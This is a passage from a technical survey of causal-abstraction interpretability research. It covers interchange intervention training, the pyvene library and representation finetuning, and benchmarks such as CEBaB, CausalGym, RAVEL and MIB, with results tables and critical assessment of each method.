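| Spelling correction that depends on context | 36.59 | 46.55 | 33.66 |
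| Word search with overlapping words and paraphrased clues | 64.13 | 64.82 | 57.52 |

Reading characters directly works much better for purely mechanical tasks. On tasks that also depend on meaning and context, IIT did best among the fine-tuned models, but by small margins. On the contextual spelling task, T5 scored 45.26 when given its input as single letters, and GPT-3, a far larger model, scored 78.40 without fine-tuning.

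The large gains on unseen tokens come partly from a technique that only IIT makes possible. Huang and colleagues averaged the 16-number code for each letter over 2,000 training examples, then used these averages to spell out a new token inside the network. This is evidence that the codes are real units, since the network could use combinations of them that it had never produced. In their plots, codes for the same letter also clustered together in the IIT model but not in ordinary T5.

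### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can use IIT to build a network with a known algorithm inside and then check whether an interpretability method finds it. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used Tracr's models as high-level models and trained more realistic transformers to match them. They found that plain IIT did not reliably produce the intended circuit.

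A weakness of IIT is that it never swaps the neurons that the alignment leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 in one of its three nodes. Suppose, for example, that *n*₁ = 3*x* + 2, *n*₂ = *x* and *n*₃ = −*x*, and the output is their sum. The output is always right because *n*₂ and *n*₃ cancel, and every swap of *n*₁ also gives the right result. But if the base is 1 and the source is 4, swapping *n*₂ alone changes the output from 5 to 8.

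By the Stanford definition, the algorithm is still a valid abstraction of this network, since *n*₂ and *n*₃ belong to the leftover group. A researcher looking for a circuit would object that two nodes outside the supposed circuit affect the output. Strict IIT (SIIT) meets this objection with an extra loss:

Σ Loss(correct answer for *b*, network's output on *b* after taking an unaligned part from *s*)

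Swapping a part outside the circuit should leave the answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until 100% of both kinds of swap succeeded on validation data. In models trained with plain IIT, parts outside the circuit often affected the output, while in the strict versions they had little effect. This difference appeared when the team replaced activations with their averages but not when it set them to zero. They say the zeroing result may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but they also note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

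InterpBench contains 86 such transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on the name-completion circuit from GPT-2. The team used the 16 main models to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which intervenes on connections one at a time, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not separated the two. The way the networks were made may have influenced the ranking, because training to 100% left them with very small gradients, which puts methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

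Researchers can also use known circuits to see what kind of mistake a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 72% and 81% of the errors of three methods on these 16 models were missed connections rather than invented ones. Sun and Toneva used strict IIT to make test networks with 2 to 6 layers that run the same program.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used models with known circuits to train a network to find circuits in other models. Its median score on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, where 1 means it ranked every true connection above every false one and 0.5 is chance. To get more training cases, they applied strict IIT to 30 further programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed their check.

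All of these models are tiny and perform a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that they are still useful as a minimum test, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on large language models. Success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work on large models.

### Explainers and self-reports

Other researchers have since used the idea behind IIT where there is no readable algorithm to build in. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write explanations for a frozen classifier of images and text. The language model receives the classifier's internal representation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers must recover the decision from the language model's output. A random 20% of neurons are swapped in both the original final layers and the copy, and an IIT loss trains the copy to respond to these interventions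 as the original does.

They prove that under their assumptions the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, and report that adding the causal losses improved their measures in most cases. But the swaps act on the final layers, not on the claims in the explanations, so a sentence could carry enough information for the copy to recover the decision and still give a false reason for it.

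*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) applies a related method to models that learn to report their own activations. A model trained only on its natural activations might guess a neuron's value from the text without reading the neuron. The researchers therefore overwrite the value with a random one during training and reward the model for reporting the new value. Unlike IIT, the method uses no source input. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on less familiar data, such as Bengali web text, than on English Wikipedia.

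### What the researcher has to supply

IIT needs an algorithm before training begins. It is most useful when people know part of a solution, as in MNIST-PVR, where the rule for the pointer is easy to write but a rule for recognising handwriting is not. If they knew the whole solution, they could usually run the algorithm instead. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, where the researchers also have to choose a causal graph and match its nodes to parts of the network. Different matches can give different results. If the causal model is biased or wrong, training builds the error into the network, a risk that Huang and colleagues also mention.

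*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tries to train a network without giving it a causal model or labels for its parts. The network has to learn to predict the effects of interventions on itself from the effects it observes.

IIT cannot explain an existing network, because it changes the network's weights. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) after training shows that the new network follows the algorithm under swaps like those it was trained on. The strict version of IIT also makes the unaligned parts of the network irrelevant to the output, but only for inputs like those used in training. It treats whole attention heads and layers as units, not subspaces.

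The largest models in these experiments are small by current standards. Distilling a 6-layer BERT took about 9 hours on four graphics processors, but matching an algorithm almost exactly can take much longer. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, researchers trained a model with strict IIT to carry out the name-completion circuit. The model had 6 layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and the final training run took 70 hours on one high-end processor.

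## pyvene and the intervention as a unit of software

Interchange interventions, distributed alignment search (DAS) and interchange intervention training (IIT) all change a network's activations while it runs, but researchers used to write new code for each project. In the *pyvene* paper, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) cited the code for their own group's DAS paper as an example of software that was hard to extend, maintain and share. They wrote pyvene to replace such code. It is a free library for PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks.

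In pyvene, an intervention is an object described by a short list of settings, whereas in most earlier tools it was a piece of code that ran once. The settings specify where in the network to act, what to do there and which numbers, if any, to learn. A researcher can save the list as a file and upload it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and someone else can load it and apply the intervention to the same network.

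### One swap, step by step

The standard example swaps activations between two prompts in GPT-2 small. The base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is".

1. The researcher loads GPT-2 and writes the configuration, which here is layer 0, the output of that layer's MLP, and the type "vanilla", meaning that the new value replaces the old one.
2. pyvene wraps the model and attaches hooks, small functions that PyTorch calls whenever a component runs. "Getter" hooks save activations and "setter" hooks overwrite them.
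3. The researcher supplies the base, the source and the token position, 3. The count starts at zero, so this is the fourth token, "Spain" in one prompt and "Italy" in the other.
4. The researcher can also limit the swap to some of the vector's 768 numbers, here numbers 10, 11 and 12.
5. GPT-2 processes the source, and a getter saves the three numbers. It then processes the base, a setter overwrites the same three numbers, and the later layers compute the answer from the result.

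Other intervention types add a vector to the activation, set it to zero, or only record it. Researchers can combine them, for example by swapping activations at layer 8 and recording those at layer 10 to train a probe on the altered run.

The saved file contains only the settings from the first step and any learned numbers. The researcher supplies the token position and the prompts later, when running the model. Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, says that others still need the source data and suggests uploading it separately. The file doesn't contain the high-level model either, although the repository has separate code for writing one and generating pairs of inputs from it. So a shared file specifies which part of the network to change, but not which variable that part is supposed to represent or which swaps its author tested. Since interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends heavily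 on the mix of swaps, the file alone is not enough to repeat a test.

### Learning the direction

Changing the intervention type turns the same experiment into DAS. In the library's example, the researcher applies a trainable rotation with one dimension to layer 8's output vector. The swap now acts along one direction, and training adjusts that direction's 768 numbers to make GPT-2 answer "Rome" on the base prompt about Spain. The library also offers Boundless DAS as an intervention type.

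If the researcher also trains all 124 million of GPT-2's own weights, the procedure becomes IIT. In pyvene, the plain swap, DAS and IIT therefore differ mainly in which parameters, if any, are trained.

Wu writes that if such training reaches a low loss, "you have a causal grab onto your model". This is a claim about control, and the illusory directions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found also provide control.

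### Swaps from several sources

A high-level model with two variables calls for swaps from two inputs at once, which pyvene can do in parallel or one after another. Both of its examples use the base "The capital of Spain is" and the sources "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is".

In the parallel version, pyvene copies the layer-3 vector at "language" from the first source and the one at "Italy" from the second into the base run. The base should then behave a little like "The language of Italy is". In the serial version, pyvene puts the vector at "language" into the run on the second source, which should make that run behave like a question about the language of Italy. It then copies the layer-10 vector at the last token of this altered run into the base. This is the recursive interchange intervention Geiger and colleagues use to describe path patching.

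"Italian" becomes the fourth most likely next word in both cases, behind "the", "a" and "not", with a probability of 3.4% in the parallel version and 3.6% in the serial one. The examples show how to write such an experiment, but readers can't tell how well this one worked because neither the paper nor the tutorial gives the probability of "Italian" without the swaps.

Recurrent networks reuse the same component for every token, so an ordinary hook would fire at every step. pyvene's hooks count the steps and act only at the chosen one.

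### The two case studies

The first case study in the 2024 paper repeats an experiment by Kevin Meng and others on where GPT2-XL stores facts. The prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the model should continue with "Seattle". Wu and colleagues add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restore one part of the network at a time to its normal value to see which part brings "Seattle" back. Testing three kinds of component at 48 layers and seven tokens takes 1,008 runs. About 20 lines of code reproduce the main figure of the original paper.

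This is a good test of the software but not new evidence about where facts are stored. Adding noise differs from the Stanford group's own swaps, but pyvene supports both.

The second case study compares DAS with probes on Pythia-6.9B. The model must continue prompts such as "John walked because" with "he" or "she", and it always chooses correctly. The prompts use 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe and a one-dimensional DAS at every layer and token position. The probe was 100% accurate almost everywhere, while DAS succeeded in far fewer places. They see this as further evidence that probes can mislead.

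The conclusion is probably right, but this probe was easy to criticize. The prompts differ only in the name, so there are at most 57 different vectors at any one place, each with 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier can usually separate so few points however they are labeled. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they tested the probe on new names, and they report no control with random labels.

### Other ways to build such a library

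Neel Nanda, one of the critics in the dispute over illusions, started TransformerLens in 2022. It rebuilds language models in a common format, so that the same kind of activation has the same name in every model, and a single call can run a prompt and return all the activations. This is convenient for exploring a model at the start of a project. pyvene can also record activations, but the researcher has to specify where first.

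A third library, nnsight, lets a researcher write ordinary PyTorch code inside a block called a trace. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains that nnsight turns this code into a graph of operations, instead of running it line by line, and then executes the graph together with the model. Researchers can also send the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on its own machines for many users to share. The code can do almost anything with the activations, so nnsight suits experiments that don't fit a standard form. SkillsCat's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, recommends nnsight for models too large for a researcher's own hardware, TransformerLens for a consistent interface across models, and pyvene for interventions that people want to share.

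pyvene's format assumes that the researcher already knows where to look. It also assumes that the new value at each place depends only on the old value, the source's value and perhaps some learned numbers. Suppose someone wants to find the neuron that differs most between two prompts and then swap only that one. In nnsight this is a few lines inside a trace. In pyvene it takes two runs or a custom function. pyvene accepts custom functions, but Wu says that saving and loading work for the built-in types, so a researcher who writes one may lose the library's main advantage.

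pyvene also assumes that the researcher knows which token positions to intervene on. The researcher gives these as numbers, which is easy for prompts built from a template, where the country, for example, is always the fourth token. In natural text the relevant word can be anywhere, so the researcher has to find it for every pair of inputs. HyperDAS trained a second network partly to solve this problem.

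All of this suits causal abstraction better than it suits exploration. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting complex interventions makes pyvene less efficient, and they hoped to spread the work over several processors as models grew.

### From swaps to fine-tuning

*ReFT*, a 2024 paper by Wu, Arora and colleagues, used the same kind of object to train language models for new tasks. The method, representation finetuning, keeps the weights fixed and learns interventions on the activations.

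Their main version, LoReFT, starts from the DAS formula. DAS replaces the base's coordinates in a subspace, *Rh*_b, with the source's coordinates, *Rh*_s. LoReFT has no source. It computes the new coordinates from the activation itself:

*h*_new = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *c* − *Rh*)

where *W* is a learned matrix of the same shape as *R*, and *c* is a learned list of *k* numbers, one for each dimension of the subspace.

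In the small AND network from the discussion of DAS, the first input lies along the direction *R* = (0.94, −0.34). If *W* is all zeros and *c* is 1, LoReFT sets the first input's coordinate to 1 for every input. On the input (0, 1), the hidden vector (0.34, 0.94) becomes (1.28, 0.60), as it did in the swap from (1, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. With other values of *W*, the new coordinate can depend on the input.

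Each LoReFT intervention on activation vectors with *n* numbers has *k*(2*n* + 1) learned numbers. With *k* = 4 and *n* = 4,096, that is 32,772, the figure SourcePulse's *pyreft by stanfordnlp* gives for the library the group released with the paper. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues applied several interventions in chosen layers to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

The usual low-compute alternative is LoRA, which also keeps the original weights fixed but learns a small correction to them. The table compares the two. Scores are percentages averaged over each task's datasets, except the instruction-following score, which is a win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

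| Task and model | LoRA score | LoReFT score | Numbers trained by LoRA (% of model) | Numbers trained by LoReFT (% of model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| Common sense, Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 0.700 | 0.026 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 0.670 | 0.025 |
| Following instructions, Llama 2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 0.125 | 0.004 |
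| Language understanding, RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 0.225 | 0.014 |

LoReFT did better on commonsense reasoning and instruction following with far fewer learned parameters, and about as well on language understanding. It did worse on arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the edits apply only to the prompt and lose influence as the answer gets longer, and because the task is harder. In another test, LoReFT trained on 1,000 examples for 18 minutes on one GPU and reached a win rate of 81.9%, slightly above LoRA's score with the full dataset.

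LoReFT's lead over its strongest rival is smaller than the table suggests. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, scored 78.1 on common sense with LLaMA 7B, 2.1 points behind LoReFT, and about half of that gap comes from one of the eight datasets, HellaSwag. Wu and colleagues copied the rivals' scores from earlier papers and ran only their own method. That probably didn't favor LoReFT, since they tuned it on separate data and say that earlier work may have tuned on the test sets. A more serious problem is that the main tables include LoRA only at its usual size. They don't show how much its scores would drop at LoReFT's size, so the claim that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters compares the sizes people used and doesn't establish how many parameters LoRA needs.

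LoReFT keeps the subspace from DAS but drops the high-level model, and with it the hypothesis that a swap was meant to test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *What is representation finetuning?*, link the method to causal abstraction through the idea that more abstraction brings more control. But more control doesn't imply more abstraction. A learned edit that makes LLaMA better at multiple-choice questions shows that the subspace can steer the answer, but not what the network stored there before. The paper calls ReFT more interpretable than its rivals, but its main experiments measure accuracy and size, and it leaves the question of why ReFT works for later.

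### pyvene in 2026

Stanford NLP's *Who are we?* describes pyvene as "where we started" and lists pyreft and AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods, among the group's other libraries. On PyPI, the main site for distributing Python software, the developers still call pyvene "under active development" in *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*. But 15 of the 17 versions listed there are from 2024, and the latest, 0.1.8, dates from 26 May 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a later change to the code on 1 September 2025.

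The project has also depended heavily on one person. According to the same index, one of its 17 contributors made about 73% of the 476 changes. That contributor was almost certainly Wu, who published the releases and has since moved to Google DeepMind.

Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,079 downloads of pyvene for one month in spring 2025, and DepScope recorded about 1,000 a week in May 2026. The two services may count differently, and automated systems make many such downloads, so these figures are weak evidence of growth but fairly good evidence that pyvene remains in use.

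The connection to NDIF is unfinished. The developers made the first changes for it in 2024, and pyvene can now wrap a model loaded with nnsight. But in early 2026 Stanford NLP's *NDIF Integration* still described remote execution as "under construction", and its example ran GPT-2 on the user's machine. A researcher who wants to swap activations in a model too large for local hardware will probably have to write the experiment in nnsight.

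## Benchmarks from CEBaB to MIB

pyvene lets two researchers run the same intervention, but it doesn't tell them whether distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a variable better than a probe does. To compare methods, they need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of inputs and a fixed rule for scoring. Members of the Stanford group helped build four of these between 2022 and 2025. For the earliest, CEBaB, a method has to predict how a model's output will change. For the later ones, a method has to supply a place inside the network, and researchers score it by swapping activations there.

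### CEBaB: predicting the effect of an edit

Suppose a classifier predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. The ideal way to measure how much the food affects its predictions is to compare its rating for a review with its rating for the same review as it would have read had the food been different and everything else the same. Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it is less reliable, because the two groups may also differ in what they say about the service.

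For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), a team from the Technion, Stanford and Ghent University, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to edit the reviews so that one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled each text for each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

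In a toy example from CEBaB, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. The rating drops to two stars if the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, and to three if the lobster isn't mentioned.

The effect of an edit on a classifier *N* is

effect = *N*(edited review) − *N*(original review)

and the score for an explanation method is its average error,

error = average over pairs of Dist(actual effect, effect the method predicts)

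where Dist is a measure of distance. If the classifier predicts four stars for the original lobster review and two for the edited one, the effect is −2, and a method that predicted −1.5 would be off by 0.5. In the benchmark itself, the classifier gives a score to each of the five ratings, so an effect is a list of five numbers. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare the direction of the two effects, their size, or both.

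The labels also let researchers compare the classifier with people. Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised the ratings of a fine-tuned BERT by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but service affected BERT's ratings about 45% more than people's. A good explanation of BERT should give the 1.42 figure, since its purpose is to describe BERT.

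CEBaB compared six published methods with a simple baseline. INLP trains linear classifiers to detect a concept in the activations, erases what those classifiers rely on, and measures how the output changes. S-Learner ignores the activations and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels. The baseline takes a different real review with the desired combination of aspects, runs the classifier on it, and subtracts the original output. The baseline best captured both the direction and the size of the effects, though INLP tied with it on direction. Of the six methods, only INLP and S-Learner matched the best score on any measure.

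The comparison was somewhat uneven. The baseline uses the aspect's new value and the other aspects' labels, which a separate classifier predicts. Four of the six methods, including INLP, get neither, so they have to predict the effect of a change without knowing the new value. Two of these four, including INLP, can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect. Still, a method with access to a network's weights should be able to beat a baseline that looks up a similar review.

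The design assumes that an edit changes one aspect and nothing else. The labels can confirm this for the other three aspects, but not for tone, length or style, and many of the edits were substantial rewrites. CEBaB also tests only predictions about outputs. The winning baseline doesn't examine the classifier's internals, which is acceptable if the aim is to predict its behavior, but the baseline can't show whether the classifier has an internal variable for food.

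*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) brought interventions on activations into this setting. The team, from Stanford and Ghent, trained a second network, the proxy, to imitate a classifier. On an ordinary review, the proxy should give the classifier's output. When someone intervenes on the proxy's representation of an aspect, it should give the output the classifier would give if that aspect of the review were different. This is close to interchange intervention training, with the classifier's outputs on edited reviews as the training targets. Training determines where the proxy represents each aspect, but the original classifier may reach the same outputs in another way, so the proxy explains the classifier's outputs better than its internal workings.

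### CausalGym: finding a grammatical feature

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), from Stanford, tests which methods find a direction in a language model's activations that controls its grammar. It adapts 28 tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of tests that psycholinguists use to check whether models expect grammatical sentences, and adds one on gender agreement. SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 examples per test, so *CausalGym* turns the tests into templates that can generate many more.

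Each item is a pair of grammatical beginnings that call for different next words. "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". Researchers run the model on the first, swap in the second's activations along one direction at one layer and word, and measure how far the model's preference moves:

effect = log( [*p*(is) / *p*(are)] before the swap × [*p*(are) / *p*(is)] after the swap )

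Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and "is" 0.1 and "are" 0.4 after it. The two ratios are 6 and 4, so the effect is log 24, or about 3.2. A swap that changes nothing has an effect of 0. For each method, Arora and colleagues took the effect at the best word position in each layer and averaged it over the layers, using 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task.

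The Alpaca study had shown that a learned subspace can force a network to produce arbitrary answers. CausalGym measures this effect by adapting the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang used for probes. In the control version, "is" becomes "dog" and "are" becomes "give". No model has learned to produce "dog" after a singular subject, so any effect on the control task must come from the method itself. A method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control.

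The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for a small and a large model from the Pythia family.

| Method | Effect, 70M | Selectivity, 70M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
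| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but in the large model only a quarter of it remains after subtracting the control. The linear probe is more selective than DAS in every model of 160 million parameters or more. A probe's selectivity can exceed its effect when the swap pushes "dog" and "give" slightly in the wrong direction.

The control barely lowers the probe's score because a probe isn't trained on the model's outputs. It learns to separate singular from plural sentences in the same way whatever the next words are. DAS learns a new direction for the control task, and training can find one that makes the model predict "dog". This doesn't prove that the direction DAS found for the real task is artificial, since the two directions may be quite different, but the raw effect does overstate how much DAS has discovered about the model.

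Arora and colleagues also used DAS to study how a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned that "any" needs a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence with "The athlete" can't. Early in training, the model moved the information almost directly from the start of the sentence to the place where it predicts the next word. Later it added intermediate stops, at the auxiliary verb "has" and then at "that". Arora and colleagues concluded that the model learns the mechanism in discrete stages. DAS also found effects in the model before any training, so a small effect early in training is weak evidence of a mechanism.

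CausalGym assumes that a grammatical feature has two values and lies along a single direction. A swap along that direction succeeds if the model then behaves as if it had read the other sentence. Because the feature alone determines the next word, a direction in a late layer that merely holds the word "are" scores as well as one that holds the fact that the subject is plural. Separating a variable from the answer it leads to requires a test in which the same variable matters for some questions and not for others.

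### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the rest

*RAVEL* (2024), by Huang, Wu and colleagues at Stanford, Tel Aviv University and the Pr(Ai)²R Group, tests whether a method can find a feature, such as a subspace, that holds one attribute of an entity without holding the others. HyperDAS later beat a version of DAS on this benchmark.

The dataset covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It gives the country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities. Templates turn these attributes into prompts such as "Paris is in the continent of", and Wikipedia sentences that mention the city also serve as source inputs. Huang and colleagues kept mainly the prompts that the model answers correctly, to study how it succeeds.

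If Paris is the base, Tokyo is the source, and a method proposes a feature for the continent, then swapping that feature should make the model place Paris in Asia. The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The two sub-scores measure how well the method meets these two requirements.

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
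- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. A feature that changes the continent in 80% of cases and leaves the other attributes unchanged in 60% scores 70%.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, swapping activations at the last token of the entity's name. One method used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns without labels to represent activations with a few features from a large dictionary. Another learned a binary mask that selects individual neurons to swap. They also introduced multi-task versions of DAS and the mask, whose training loss also penalizes changes to the other attributes. The test data contained either entities or sentence templates absent from training.

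| Method | What it learns from | Score, new entities | Score, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | effects of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | effects of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | effects of swaps, including isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
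| Multi-task DAS | effects of swaps, including isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that does nothing would get a Cause close to 0 and an Iso close to 100, for a score of about 50. On new entities, only the methods trained on swaps scored higher. The SAE probably lost points partly because it can't reproduce the original activations exactly, so using it disturbs answers that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues reported each method's score at the layer that did best on the test data, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

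PCA and the SAE were at a further disadvantage because the team chose their features for each attribute with a classifier that predicts the attribute from the features, while the mask and DAS selected theirs by the effects of swaps. The SAE was also fairly small, with 16,384 features.

Swapping the continent feature found by ordinary DAS also changed the timezone 62% of the time. Multi-task training largely removed this kind of side effect, but no method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, which suggests that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes the name.

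RAVEL treats each attribute as a variable that can change on its own, but a city's country determines its continent. Suppose a model stores the country and works out the continent from it. If a researcher finds the right feature and changes Paris's country to Japan, the model will output that Paris is in Asia, and the benchmark will count this as a failure of isolation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may not be separable in a given model, and regard this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. A low score can therefore mean that the method is poor or that the model does not separate the attributes, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than any single score.

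### MIB: scoring circuits

By 2025 the evaluation effort had spread well beyond Stanford. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has 23 authors, and only one of them, Jing Huang, was at Stanford. Aaron Mueller of Boston University, Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group and Sarah Wiegreffe of Ai2 led its tracks. The others, apart from one independent researcher, came from the Technion, Northeastern, Brown, MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zürich and the universities of Amsterdam and Buenos Aires. The team complained that researchers usually tested new methods in ways they chose themselves, so nobody could tell whether a new method was an improvement.

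MIB has one track for circuits and one for causal variables. Both use four tasks:

- completing a sentence with the right name, as in the example about John and Mary;
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer;
- answering multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, from a dataset called ARC.

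MIB uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each base input comes with fixed source inputs. The organisers can score submissions on a private test set that nobody has trained on.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a model by importance. Researchers keep the top-ranked ones and give all the others the activations from a source input that has a different answer. They then measure *m*, how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the source's answer, as a difference between logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities). The circuit's faithfulness is

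*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit))

Suppose *m*, the margin by which the right answer outscores the wrong one, is 5 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit, in which every connection carries the source's activations. A circuit with an *m* of 3 then has a faithfulness of (3 + 3)/(5 + 3), or 0.75. A circuit with an *m* of 9 has a faithfulness of 1.5, because its *m* is higher than the full model's. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that lower *m*.

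The team measured *f* for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarised the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of *f*, so higher is better and values above 1 raise the score. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best and values above 1 count as errors. If *f* were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD 0.5. CPR is useful for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes.

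Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best methods overall were versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection instead of running every swap. The version that combines it with integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.02 for name completion in Qwen and 0.22 for the harder science questions in Llama. Methods that ranked whole components instead of connections did much worse, partly because including one component brings in all its outgoing connections.

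Surprisingly, running every swap exactly was not always better than estimating the effects. On name completion, the exact method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. The team had used fewer examples for it because it is slow. It also tests one connection at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

### MIB: scoring variables

A submission to the other track consists of a layer and token, a reversible map that turns the activation vector there into a list of features, and the subset of features that supposedly holds a given variable. Researchers then compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) against a high-level model.

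One of the high-level models adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to. Its variable "carry" is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more. For example, the carry is 1 for the base input 17 + 25 and 0 for the source input 30 + 47. If the high-level model uses the source's carry on the base input, it answers 32 instead of 42. The test succeeds if the network also answers 32 when the proposed features are replaced with their values from the source.

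For the multiple-choice tasks, the high-level model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base has the letters A to D and the right answer is fourth, while the source has the letters Q to T and the right answer is second. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer "B", and swapping the letter variable should make it answer "R". The two swaps therefore lead to different predictions, which isn't possible with CausalGym's pairs. The track also includes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL.

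The team compared DAS with four other ways of choosing features. The simplest swaps the full vector. The other three learn a mask over neurons, over the directions in which activations vary most (PCA), or over the features of publicly available SAEs. The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry | Country | Continent |
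|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) | 75 (83) |
| Mask over neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) | 68 (80) |
| Mask over PCA directions | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) | 62 (74) |
| Mask over SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) | 64 (72) |
| Full vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) | 53 (62) |

In MIB, DAS did best in nearly every case, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. AxBench, which tests how well methods can steer a model, had also found that SAEs did poorly compared with simple baselines. In MIB's multiple-choice task, the answer letter is easy to find in the best layer even with the full vector, so the average over layers shows the differences between methods better.

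The results for cities are modest. Half of the city prompts ask about the attribute being swapped and half ask about another one, so an intervention that did nothing would again get about 50%. DAS reached 64% on the country attribute in its best layer. All the methods did poorly on the carry variable, and in Gemma they were at chance. The MIB team suggested that these models may not compute a carry, or may store it in a non-linear form that none of the methods can find.

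### The shared task and the results of 2026

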